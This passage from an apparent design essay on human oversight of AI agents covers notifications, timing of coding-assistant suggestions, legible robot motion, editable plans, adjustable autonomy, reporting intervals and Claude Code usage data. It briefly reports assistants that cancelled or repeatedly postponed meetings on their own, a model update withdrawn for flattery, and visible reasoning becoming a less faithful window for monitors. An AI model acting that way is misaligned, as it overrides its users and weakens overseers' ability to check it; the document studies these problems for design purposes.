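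The first real fault came at 5:30 one morning in January 2004, when the control software lost communication and stopped. Ariel tried to alert the engineer on duty, but the battery in the team's only pager was dead, and he learned of the fault when he got to work at nine. Colleagues who arrived before him had realised there was a problem but didn't phone him because they assumed he had already been paged. The team bought pagers for all the engineers and reminded everyone to phone as well.

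In March the team simulated a fault without telling the engineers when it would happen, choosing a time when both the engineer on duty and the backup were in meetings. The engineers still resolved the problem in about an hour, but they found that the pages made little sense away from the screen. A page has to name the task and give some background, such as what went wrong or that the first engineer hasn't responded.

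The other two alerts of this kind were false alarms. The senior engineer could set one off by accident while working on the control system. Ariel also displayed where each engineer had last logged in, which was as useful for judging an alarm as information about the machine. The person on duty learned to check whether the senior engineer was in the laboratory and, if he was, to phone him.

Schreckenghost and colleagues have only anecdotal evidence that the new system shortened the time to recover from faults. The case is still a warning that a notification can make people less careful about keeping each other informed. A designer can avoid part of the problem by having the agent show whether anyone has acknowledged the alert.

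### When coding assistants should speak up

Researchers have since tested the timing of interruptions in experiments with coding assistants. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had 65 students write programs for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one that also offered unprompted suggestions. The standard version of the second assistant waited until the student had been idle for five seconds and left at least 20 seconds between offers. It offered help immediately if the code produced an error. Each suggestion appeared as a one-sentence summary that the student could expand.

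A second version could also preview a suggestion in the student's code. A third, "persistent" version left only five seconds between offers and made as many as five suggestions at a time instead of three.

| Version | Increase in test cases passed, compared with chat | Students who preferred it to chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 18% | 90% |
| With preview | 12% | 80% |
| Persistent | 12% | 47% |

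The persistent version raised performance about as much as the version with previews, but fewer than half of the students who tried it wanted it. Students expanded more suggestions from the persistent version than from the standard one and copied fewer into their code, though these differences weren't statistically significant. A company that measured only finished work could ship an assistant that many people would turn off.

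It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the assistants speaking up, because they could also see the student's code and the ordinary chat assistant couldn't. Some students gave this as their reason for preferring the assistants that spoke up. A fairer comparison would have given both kinds of assistant the same access to the code.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) makes a closer comparison, since its three assistants all used the same model and the same basic instructions. Eighteen computer science students each tried one that only answered requests, one that also intervened unasked, and one that intervened and showed what it was doing. The third had its own cursor in the code and a label such as "Writing code...". The students took about the same time to finish with each assistant. They engaged with 53% of the 398 interventions and ignored or missed 35%, while the other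 12% disrupted their work.

The students rated how disruptive each version of the assistant was on a seven-point scale. The version that only answered requests scored 1.6, while the versions that intervened scored 4.6 without an activity display and 3.8 with one. The 0.8 difference could be due to chance in a group this small, so the support for activity displays is tentative. Eight students said the display helped them follow what the assistant was doing, but a few found it distracting or thought it took up too much of the screen.

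The experiment also tested the common assumption that a pause in activity means a person has attention to spare. The assistant used a threshold of 30 seconds without activity, but students said they were often thinking hard at those moments. The assistant did better after the student had finished something.

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among 15 professional developers who used an assistant on their own projects for five days. The assistant offered to review code after a developer committed changes, and offered help after a developer made an unclear request or rejected one of the AI's edits.

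| Moment of the offer | People studied | Offers they took up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After pasting or changing several lines | Students | 73% |
| After running the program | Students | 67% |
| After committing changes | Professionals | 52% |
| After making an unclear request | Professionals | 46% |
| After rejecting an edit by the AI | Professionals | 31% |

The two groups used different assistants, so only comparisons within each group are very informative. The developers dismissed 62% of the offers made just after they had rejected an edit, although a rejection might suggest that they needed more help. One developer compared these offers to advertising. The field study was small, and the number of computers running the assistant fell from 18 to eight by the fifth day. Kuo and colleagues also found that only 27% of the developers considered the suggestions reliable, so a well-timed offer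 may get attention even when the suggestion is unreliable.

Developers responded to suggestions in 45 seconds on average when the assistant started the exchange, and 101 seconds when they started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign that well-timed suggestions are easier to understand. Another possible explanation is that people ask for help with harder problems.

Bad timing may also make people pay less attention to later messages. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) cites evidence that developers who are shown suggestions too aggressively often dismiss them without reading them. If an agent interrupts people over trivial things, they may ignore it when it reports something serious, as happened with cockpit alarms.

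These experiments concern short suggestions to someone at a screen. An agent that works alone for longer has fewer natural pauses to use. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Among those who had stepped in because an agent was using too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check in when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others. A designer could start with a few check-ins that most developers want and let people add others after something goes wrong.

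### Reports too long to check

When an agent finishes a long job, its report may be accurate and well timed but longer than anyone will read. In the same survey, 55% of developers found it hard to review large or multi-file changes, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Most (69%) agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code that agents produce. Only 20% said they logged or audited what agents did.

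People who read one part of an agent's output carefully don't necessarily read the rest carefully. In one survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one type of action, such as accessing the internet or running a destructive command, without looking closely. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who inspected diffs, or line-by-line displays of changes, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without looking closely, including destructive commands. The survey relied on self-reported habits and can't establish cause. Still, it seems plausible that people check more carefully when they have something specific to look at.

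Suppose an agent has updated 40 files and isn't sure about two of them. Its report is better if it starts with those two files and the question about each, then lists what the agent changed and which tests it ran, with links to the details. If the report describes all 40 files in order, the reader has to find the two uncertain ones. NASA's engineers similarly needed a summary of the situation with easy access to the rest.

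If the doubtful cases come first, people will pay less attention to the other 38 files, so the reviewer should spot-check a few of those too, as with the invoices the agent was confident about. The list of changes and test results should come from the version-control and testing software, not from the agent's own summary.

### Visible reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act, and some products show users this text or a summary of it. It can give a supervisor the kind of remark Norman wanted from the autopilot. For example, an agent that can't open a supplier's current price list might write that it will use last year's prices. A clerk who reads this can stop the agent before the wrong prices reach any invoices, whereas a report written at the end might not mention the substitution.

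Visible reasoning is especially useful for explaining the "why" in a status message, and it may reveal a misunderstanding before the agent acts. But a long job can produce far more of it than a person will read, so developers also use software to search it for signs of trouble. The text is also an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer, because the stated reason for a choice can be sensible even when the choice depended on something else.

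An agent's visible reasoning is also becoming a less dependable source of feedback. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Norman thought designers left feedback out of the silent autopilot partly because the equipment worked without it, and the same may happen with AI agents. Earlier language models often did better on hard problems when they wrote out their steps, which also gave supervisors some feedback. If newer models don't need to do this, a developer who cares only about the answer has less reason to keep the steps. Designers can still require the agent to report which sources it used and which checks it ran. The clerk can then compare an invoice with the current price list, even if the model didn't write down why it used the old one.

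## Designing predictability: letting people know what comes next

A clerk who compares a finished invoice with the current price list can catch an agent's mistake only after the agent has made it. To prevent the mistake, or just to keep out of the agent's way, the clerk needs to know what the agent is about to do.

Norman illustrated the difference with a car's rear lights. Brake lights come on as the driver slows down, so the driver behind has to react to something already happening. A turn signal comes on before the turn, so the driver behind can drop back, a cyclist can avoid passing on that side, and a passenger who knows the road is closed can say so.

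An agent that says "I'm going to move your meeting to Thursday" is giving advance notice, like a driver using a turn signal, as long as it waits long enough for someone to object. If it says "I've moved your meeting to Thursday," people learn of the change only after the agent has made it.

### From animal signals to agent rules

Animals also signal an action before they take it. Feltovich and colleagues argue that this gap lets others join in, help or get away. They took the rule about facing a conversation partner from one of W. John Smith's ten kinds of animal signal: being available or unavailable, seeking a particular activity, being open to one, attack or escape, mating, staying with the group, indecision, moving, staying put, and paying attention to something.

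Three of these show how an observation can become a rule for the Personal Satellite Assistant, the flying robot:

| Signal | What animals do | Rule for the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unavailable | Some give chittering barks to keep others away | During a task that nobody may interrupt, blink a red light and take on no other task |
| About to move | Geese toss their heads | Before moving more than a set distance, signal for a set number of seconds, and don't move until then |
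| Undecided | Some freeze, pace from side to side or suddenly start grooming | If unable to choose within a set time, stop, show that it is stuck and list the options |

Feltovich and colleagues wrote the first two rules. The third is an illustration, because for indecision they suggested only that an agent might show that it is confused so that it gets help.

Without the ban on other tasks, the robot could blink red and still accept jobs, and the crew would soon learn to ignore the light. The designer still has to choose the distance and time in the rule about moving, and watching a crew would help with both. A one-second signal may be too short for someone floating with their back to the robot, while a ten-second signal before every small move would make the robot frustrating to work with.

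An animal's signal is only a clue to what it will do, and a vague signal can be useful when the animal's next move depends on how others respond. An agent can similarly tell people that its next step depends on their response, for example by writing "I'll archive these files at five unless you want to keep them."

The analogy is most useful as a checklist of signals. Most engineers would think of a warning before a move, since lorries already beep when they reverse, but they might not think of a signal for staying put or being undecided. Other parts are strained. The nearest equivalent to a mating display that Feltovich and colleagues offer is a Palm handheld computer beeping when someone puts it in its cradle.

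The analogy also can't show whether people will understand a signal. Norman points out that flashing your headlights at a narrow bridge means "keep out of my way" in Mexico and "please go ahead" in Britain. An astronaut could likewise take a blinking red light to mean that the robot is busy, broken or low on power. Feltovich and colleagues planned to test predictability by comparing what people expected the robot to do with what it did, but they reported no results.

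### Predictable and legible movement

A robot's movement can signal its intentions. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer would expect if they knew the robot's goal, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that these two properties can conflict, although roboticists had often assumed that a robot that moves as people expect will also make its intentions clear.

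Suppose a robot's hand is 40 cm from two cups that stand 10 cm apart, and the robot is reaching for the one on the right. The predictable movement is a straight line to that cup. But a straight line to the left cup would look almost the same at first, so a person watching has to wait to see which cup the robot is reaching for. If the hand swings out to the right, the person can tell sooner, but would not have expected such a roundabout route.

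The mathematics, which Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out in full, starts from a cost, *C*. This is whatever the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of its path. The cheaper a path is, the more predictable it is:

predictability = exp(−*C*(path))

For legibility, the robot has to estimate what the observer would guess from the part of the path so far. The estimate depends on how much of a detour the path would be if the robot were going to a given cup:

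detour = cost so far + lowest cost from here to the cup − lowest cost from the start to the cup

*P*(cup | path so far) ∝ *P*(cup) × exp(−detour)

Here *P*(cup) is how likely the observer thought that cup was before the hand moved. The legibility of the whole path is the average probability that the observer gives to the right answer:

legibility = ∫ *P*(intended cup | path up to time *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

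The weight *f*(*t*) is larger near the start, because a correct guess is more useful early on.

For the two cups, let the cost be the distance in centimetres and assume both cups are equally likely beforehand. After the hand has moved 10 cm forward, the numbers are:

| Path | Hand's position to the right | Detour if going to the right cup | Detour if going to the left cup | Probability of the right cup |
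| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight | 1.25 cm | 0 | 0.4 cm | 60% |
| Swinging out | 6 cm | 1.4 cm | 3.3 cm | 87% |

So if the robot travels 1.4 cm further, its goal is much clearer a quarter of the way through the reach. Measuring distance in different units would change the percentages but not which path is clearer.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot or a person reaching for one of two objects. Viewers who had to stop the video once they knew the goal tended to give correct answers earlier with the legible path. The effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in their scores. The straight path matched expectations better for the dot and, less clearly, for the person, but not for the robot. Five more people, asked how they thought the robot would reach, gave five different answers. One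 thought its hand was so big that it would have to go around the other object. A designer therefore can't work out which motion people will expect by looking only at the robot.

Exaggerating a movement also helps only up to a point. In another experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa showed 90 people the first half of a dot's path. The participants were more confident about which of two goals the dot was heading for, and more often correct, when it swung out moderately than when it went straight or swung out very far. With the widest swing, more of them suspected that the dot was going to neither goal.

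A more realistic test used a robot that fetched coloured cups for tea orders while a person collected the matching ingredients. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people work with three kinds of robot motion: predictable, legible and "functional". Functional motion reached the cup without hitting anything but could twist about on the way.

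When two cups stood close together, people recognised the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. They didn't finish the order significantly faster, partly because some looked back to check their guess. When the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage. Functional motion did worst, but the researchers had deliberately picked its least legible paths, so the comparison exaggerates how bad ordinary motion planning is.

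Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible motion, and participants also tended to rate it as more predictable, although it was less direct. Dragan and colleagues think people came to see the motion that helped them as the natural one. Designers who want to know whether an agent is predictable should therefore ask people, before it acts, what it will do, because a satisfaction survey afterwards may only measure whether the work went well.

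### Designs copied from human teams

Knowing which cup a robot will reach for helps with a single movement. For a longer job, people also need to know who will do which part and when. In *Improved Human-Robot Team Performance Using Chaski, A Human-Inspired Plan Execution System*, Shah, Wiken and colleagues (2011) drew on studies of military, medical and flight crews, including the Navy research on volunteering information. They adopted three habits of effective teams: members divide up the work as they go, announce when they start and finish a task, and try not to keep each other waiting.

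A robot using Chaski starts with a shared plan that lists the activities, their required order, the deadlines, who can do what and how long each person or robot takes. The robot chooses its next activity just before starting it, and favours choices that keep its partner from standing idle.

In the experiment, 16 people each built three structures from toy blocks with a robot called Nexi. The materials were in bags on the floor, and either partner could fetch them. For eight people, Chaski decided which bag Nexi fetched, while the other eight had to tell Nexi aloud which bag to fetch each time.

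| Average | Person gives orders | Chaski decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time the person spent waiting | 44 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Time to finish, first attempt | 15.4 minutes | 13.6 minutes |
| Time to finish, second attempt | 12.1 minutes | 11.2 minutes |

The fall in waiting time was statistically significant, but the differences in finishing time were not. Even if people had spent all 38 saved seconds on the task, they would have finished only about 5% sooner. The groups differed significantly on only one of 17 questionnaire statements, with people who worked with Chaski agreeing more strongly that the robot was trustworthy. Chance alone would produce about one such difference.

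In both groups, the partners announced when they started and finished each activity, so the announcements can't explain why one group waited less. The experiment shows that a robot can save its partner time by taking the initiative instead of waiting for orders. It doesn't show that the robot has to imitate a human team to do so, since any sensible scheduling program might have done as well. The human habits may still have helped Shah and colleagues choose the program's goals.

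The partners also had to finish anything they announced, because Chaski couldn't revise its plan if somebody changed their mind. This made the announcements completely reliable, but people in a real workplace couldn't follow such a rule for long.

Human teams also use cross-training, in which members learn each other's jobs by swapping roles. *Human-Robot Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) describes a test of this practice in which a person placed three screws and a robot drilled them. Some people wanted each screw drilled straight away, while others wanted to place all three first.

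The pair trained in a simulation, alternating between two phases:

1. In their normal roles, the robot recorded what the person did after each of its own actions, and updated its estimate of what the person would do next.
2. They then swapped. The person drilled, and the robot learned from this which drilling actions the person preferred at each point.

Half of the roughly 36 participants trained this way. The others kept their own role throughout and rated each robot action as good, neutral or bad. Afterwards, the robot's plan matched 96% of the drilling actions that the cross-trained people wanted, compared with 75% in the other group.

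Everyone then worked with a real robot. To compare people with the same preference, Nikolaidis and Shah timed the 20 who wanted to place each screw while the robot drilled the previous one. Those who had cross-trained moved at the same time as the robot for 5.4 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds for the others, an increase of 71%. They spent 7.2 seconds waiting, compared with 10.2, a decrease of 29%. The researchers report a 41% decrease, but that is how much longer the other group waited. Some of the waiting happened because people weren't sure what the robot would do next.

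The gains are large, but swapping roles also gave the robot a demonstration of its own job, which contains much more information than a rating of "good" or "bad". A third group that demonstrated the drilling without swapping roles would have shown how much the swap itself added. The demonstration is probably the easiest part to adopt for a language-model agent. A clerk could process five invoices while the agent watches, then check how the agent would handle the next five before letting it process the rest.

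### Plans that people can edit

A language-model agent can show people what it will do next by sharing its plan, where a robot might use the movement of its arm. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system built at Microsoft that can browse the web, write code and edit files. If a request is unclear, the system asks a question. It then lists the steps it intends to take, which the user can edit directly or change by sending a message. It starts only when the user accepts the plan.

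Suppose someone asks the agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop, and the agent's plan begins with a search on Amazon. If the user knows that only Microsoft's own shop officially sells the charger, they can change that step in a few seconds. The agent was about to look in the wrong shop, and a clarifying question wouldn't have helped because the request was already clear.

Mozannar and colleagues wrote the plan's steps in ordinary language. A plan written as a computer program could handle more complicated conditions, but fewer people could read it. The researchers hypothesize that a shared plan will settle ambiguities, draw on the user's knowledge and planning skills, and make the agent easier to oversee. Their qualitative user studies can show how people work with such a plan, but can't measure how much it improves people's predictions of what the agent will do.

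A plan accepted at the start can soon be out of date. If an agent is asked to buy a charger and it is out of stock, every later step may change. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for scientists in which planning continues during the work. The plan is in the scientist's own document, and each step is assigned to either the scientist or the agent. After the agent has searched for papers, the scientist can add one that it missed, take over the next step or rewrite the rest of the plan.

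In a laboratory study with 16 researchers, Cocoa was easier to steer than a chat assistant and about as easy to use. Seven researchers then used it in their own work for a week and found the explicit division of steps valuable. Both groups were small, and people can steer an agent without knowing what it will do next. But a step marked with the scientist's name at least shows where the agent will stop and wait.

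People may not need to see very far ahead, since even developers with long plans in Huang and colleagues' study let the agent carry out only a few steps at a time. A reliable preview of the next few steps is probably more useful than a detailed forecast of the whole job that has to be revised after the third step.

### Variation between runs

A written plan lets people predict what an agent will do on one run. It helps less with the next run, because language models usually generate text partly at random, and a small difference early on can lead the agent to act differently later. For example, the agent in *Lost in Simulation* completed some shopping tasks on some runs and failed the same tasks on others.

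Variation makes it hard for people to learn what to expect. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting a daily report right, independently each day. It has a 73% chance of getting the first three reports right, after which its supervisor may reasonably stop checking. But it has only a 59% chance of getting through a five-day week without a mistake.

Magentic-UI partly addresses this problem by letting users save a plan that worked and run it again. Someone who books the same shuttle to work every week then sees the same steps each time. The agent can still carry out a step differently, for example if the booking page has changed, but the user can compare its actions with the saved plan.

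### Updates that change what people have learned

When a developer replaces an agent's model, what people have learned about the agent's habits may no longer apply. In 2019 a group led by Gagan Bansal showed that an update can make an AI system more accurate and still make the person and system perform worse together. The person has learned when to trust the old version, and the new one makes mistakes in different situations.

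For example, suppose the agent reads 1,000 invoices a month, 100 of them handwritten, and the clerk has learned to check the handwritten ones.

| | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistakes on handwritten invoices | 40 | 5 |
| Mistakes on printed invoices | 0 | 15 |
| Total mistakes | 40 | 20 |
| Mistakes the clerk misses | 0 | 15 |

The new version makes half as many mistakes, but 15 wrong payments now get through because the clerk is still checking the wrong invoices.

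Bansal's group proposed measuring compatibility, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. If the old version also misread the five handwritten invoices that the new one does, compatibility is 945 out of 960, or 98%. A high percentage can be falsely reassuring, so the developer also needs to look at what kind of invoice the 15 newly misread ones were. Before switching, the company could run both versions on last month's invoices and show the clerk where they differ.

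Chatbot users notice such changes. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it made the model too flattering. In August the company replaced its older models in ChatGPT with GPT-5, then brought GPT-4o back for paying customers after complaints. These users mostly objected to a change in manner, and none of them had to fit their work around the chatbot's next action. A change in when an agent asks or what it does unprompted could be more disruptive when it shares a job with several people, though there is little direct evidence on how teams cope.

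### When a surprise is better

Making an agent predictable can prevent it from doing the best thing. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in a game where it played a move that expert commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo would have been a weaker player if it had been limited to moves that people expected. Feltovich and colleagues accept a version of this objection, and warn against making agents too rigid to cope with anything new.

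AlphaGo, however, was playing against Lee and did not need to help him see what was coming. A human partner taking alternate moves with it might have wasted the brilliant move by not knowing how to follow it. Predictability therefore matters more when someone else has to act on what the agent does. An agent looking for a proof or a better timetable can search in any way, however strange, as long as it gives people notice before the result affects them.

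The signalling rule for the flying robot restricts when the robot may move but not where, so it can take an unexpected route if it signals first. The delay from signalling could be harmful in an emergency, such as a fire at the other end of the module, so the designer might waive the rule in emergencies and accept the risk of a collision.

People may rely too much on an agent they find familiar, and this objection is harder to answer. Mozannar and colleagues say that a shared plan can reduce the need for close monitoring, but they also cite evidence that people and AI systems often do worse together because people rely on the AI too much or too little. In the tea experiment, people kept working even beside the robot's erratic arm. Dragan and colleagues suspect that the laboratory setting made participants trust the robot too much.

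A plan may not help people predict what an agent will do if they accept it out of habit. Someone who has approved the same nine steps every morning for a month is unlikely to read closely when a tenth step is added that cancels an existing booking. The agent's interface can compare each plan with the last one the user accepted and put the new step at the top.

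## Designing responsiveness to human control

Someone who notices that a new step in an agent's plan would cancel a booking needs a way to block that step. Responsiveness to human control, or directability, includes a stop button, but people often want something less drastic, such as having the agent leave bookings alone until they are out of a meeting and carry on with everything else.

### Adjusting how much an agent may do

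Adjustable autonomy means changing, during the work, how much an agent may do without asking. A scale of automation levels makes this look like a single dial. Bradshaw's group, drawing on earlier work at NASA, treated it as several things that people can change separately. These examples for the flying robot are invented:

| What people can change | Example | What the change can cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
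| Types of task | Let it look for lost tools as well as carry video calls | Someone has to check that it can do the new task |
| Functions it controls | Let it choose its route while an astronaut points the camera | The two may work against each other |
| Duration | Let it work alone for an hour instead of ten minutes | A mistake lasts longer before anyone notices |
| When it may or must interrupt people | Let it wake the crew for a gas leak but not for a low battery | Lost sleep, or a missed warning |
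| When it may override manual control | Let it brake if an astronaut steers it towards a colleague | The controls may fail to respond when the astronaut is right |

The last row conflicts with Billings's principle that people must be in command, but it is sometimes reasonable for software to override a person. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have software that pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground, because pilots sometimes black out in tight turns. The software waits until nearly the last moment, by which time an alert pilot would already have reacted, and the pilot can override it. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how dangerous a badly designed override can be.

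The designer also has to decide who may change these settings. Letting the agent decide can cause problems, as a group led by Milind Tambe at the University of Southern California found in 2000. Its members had software assistants that could reschedule their meetings. The first version learned from its user's past choices when to ask and when to act, and it acted if the user didn't answer in time. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after its user didn't answer a question. Another postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

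A later version planned a series of actions. It could ask the user, postpone the meeting briefly to gain time, ask again, and decide for itself only when waiting longer would cause more trouble than a wrong decision. It also accounted for the nuisance each postponement caused everyone else at the meeting.

A simpler default lets an agent reduce its own autonomy at any time but requires permission to increase it. This is usually safer, but it can make things worse, such as when a robot hands responsibility for a gas leak back to a sleeping crew.

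People also have to remember each change they make. A clerk might let the invoice agent make small payments without approval on a busy Friday and then forget about it. The permission should expire automatically that evening, or the agent will still be using it on Monday.

### Strong, silent systems

Researchers on automation call a machine "strong" and "silent" if it can do a lot on its own but gives people little idea of what it is doing. Bradshaw's group warned in particular against such systems with only two modes, fully automatic and fully manual. People have almost nothing to do while the automation works, then get the whole job back at once when it fails, often because conditions have become too difficult for the machine.

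In June 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot switched itself off. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and the two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, while working out which instruments to trust. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot signalled that it was disconnecting, and the co-pilots made serious errors, so the design of the automation was only part of the cause.

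An office agent can produce a milder version of this. If it processes invoices silently for six months and then fails on a new format, the clerk is left with a long queue and may have forgotten how to handle the awkward cases. Passing the clerk a few awkward invoices every day would take some time but keep the clerk in practice.

### Three rules for keeping people in control

Bradshaw's group wrote policies intended to avoid the two extremes. In plain words, three of them are:

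1. If time *T* has passed since the agent's last report, it must report its status.
2. A trusted operator may lift a prohibition, unless the prohibition is critical.
3. If nobody else is monitoring something that needs monitoring, the agent must take over.

The first rule also helps people detect crashes. Once they expect a report every hour, a missing one suggests that the agent has crashed. Separate software has to check for missing reports, because a crashed agent can't report its own crash.

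The second rule goes further than OCAMS, which let officers overrule single proposals. For example, the flying robot might be forbidden to enter the sleeping quarters at night and forbidden ever to block a hatch. An astronaut could lift the first ban to have the robot look for her glasses, but not the second. Someone has to decide beforehand which prohibitions people can lift, and may decide wrongly for an emergency nobody imagined. The system also has to verify who is giving the order. An email to a language-model agent that claims to come from the finance director doesn't prove that the director sent it, so software outside the model should check the sender's identity.

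The third rule is awkward to trigger because it depends on something not happening. When NASA's water recycling system failed one morning in 2004, colleagues assumed that the engineer on duty already knew, and an agent could make the same assumption. The agent needs a record of who is monitoring what, with entries that expire unless the person renews them. When someone returns, the agent also has to hand the monitoring back explicitly. Otherwise, the person and the agent may each stop watching because the other seems to be doing it.

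### Choosing the reporting interval

The designer has to choose *T* in the first rule. If *T* is too short, people spend their day reading reports, and if it is too long, the agent can work for hours on the wrong thing. The calculation below uses invented numbers to show how to balance the two.

Suppose that each report takes *c* minutes of a person's attention. The agent takes a wrong turn *r* times per minute on average, and each minute until someone notices costs *w* minutes of work. Reporting every *T* minutes therefore costs *c*/*T* per minute. A wrong turn is equally likely at any point between two reports, so it lasts *T*/2 minutes on average before the next report reveals it. Adding the two costs gives:

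cost per minute = *c*/*T* + *r* · *w* · *T*/2

As *T* grows, the first part falls and the second rises. The total is lowest where its rate of change is zero:

−*c*/*T*² + *r* · *w*/2 = 0

*T* = √(2*c*/(*r* · *w*))

Let a report take 2 minutes to read, let the agent take one wrong turn in 600 minutes, and let each minute until someone notices waste one minute of work. Then *T* is √(2 × 2 × 600), or about 49 minutes. Here is how that compares with other intervals:

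| Minutes between reports | Reading, per hour of work | Losses, per hour of work | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 8.00 minutes | 0.75 minutes | 8.75 minutes |
| 30 | 4.00 | 1.50 | 5.50 |
| 49 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 4.90 |
| 120 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 7.00 |
| 480 | 0.25 | 24.00 | 24.25 |

The designer doesn't need precise figures, because an interval half or twice the best one raises the total by only 25%. Large errors in the assumptions matter more:

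| Changed assumption | Best interval |
| --- | --- |
| Each report costs 12 minutes, because it breaks the reader's concentration | 120 minutes |
| The agent goes wrong four times as often | 24 minutes |
| Each minute until someone notices wastes ten minutes of work | 15 minutes |
| The reader spots a wrong turn in only half of the reports that should reveal it | 28 minutes |

The calculation also assumes that losses build up steadily, but deleting a database or sending a mistaken payment does most of its damage at once. Reporting more often doesn't prevent that, so the agent has to ask before taking such actions. Mistakes may also be more common at the start of a job, when the agent may have misunderstood the request, which is a reason to have it report after five minutes and less often later.

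The formula also doesn't account for what else the reader is doing. The designer can treat *T* as a maximum and let the agent report earlier if the person reaches a natural break, or use notification thresholds to decide whether something is urgent enough to report immediately. The formula also covers only one agent. If it were applied separately to each of ten agents, the person supervising them would get a report about every five minutes and spend 40% of the day reading reports.

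### Approval and interruption

Reports are useful only if people can do something about what they read. They have several ways to intervene, and each requires something different from the agent:

| Intervention | What the agent has to do | How it tends to fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | Show exactly what it will do, and wait | People approve by habit |
| Interruption | Pause promptly and keep its place | The agent or the person loses the context |
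| Correction | Apply the change to finished work as well as to what remains | The agent acknowledges the change but keeps to its old plan |
| Stopping | End everything it has started and leave things in a known state | It leaves work half-finished |
| Handover | Pass on what is done, what is open and what is urgent | The next person gets the job without the background |

An agent asking for approval should show the action itself as well as a description, since a description like "tidy up old files" might mean deleting a whole folder. If the action changes after the person approves it, the agent has to ask again. It should treat silence as a refusal, unless someone has agreed otherwise.

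Many people stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some of the increase may come from people changing a setting they never liked.

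Developers could make people less likely to approve requests out of habit by having agents ask only before irreversible actions. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would ask about four of them, and someone is much more likely to read four requests than 500. But Claude itself classified the actions, one at a time, and a series of reversible steps can still cause harm. For example, an agent might copy a private file into a shared folder, and a colleague might read it before anyone deletes the copy.

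Experienced users of Claude Code also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift in strategy from checking each step in advance to intervening when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, and it fits the accounts of the developers who described waiting and reviewing as separate stages of their work. But people who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from the others from the start. They may also give Claude harder jobs. Nobody interrupted in the remaining 91% of turns, which could mean that the work was going well or that nobody was watching.

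The agent can also stop itself. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reasons on each side were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
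| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

These figures are more encouraging than the earlier experiments, in which chat models hardly ever asked questions. But Anthropic points out that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. People most often interrupt Claude to supply context or corrections, some of which it might have obtained earlier by asking a well-chosen question.

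The median length of these turns was about 45 seconds. By January 2026, only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes, so a rule to report every 49 minutes would hardly ever have applied. That one-in-a-thousand length had nearly doubled in three months. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

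Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. In Bradshaw's terms, the agents' self-sufficiency exceeds their self-directedness. That may be true on average, but a company deciding whether to let an agent pay suppliers also has to consider how bad a rare mistake would be.

### Corrections during a task

When a person corrects an agent partway through a job, the agent has to continue with the change and may also have to redo earlier work. Suppose an agent has converted 100 of 200 invoices into pounds when the clerk tells it that the exchange rate is wrong. The agent has to use the new rate for the rest, redo the first 100, and find and fix anything it calculated from them, such as a monthly total. If it only replies "Thanks, I'll use the new rate" and carries on, the first 100 invoices may stay wrong.

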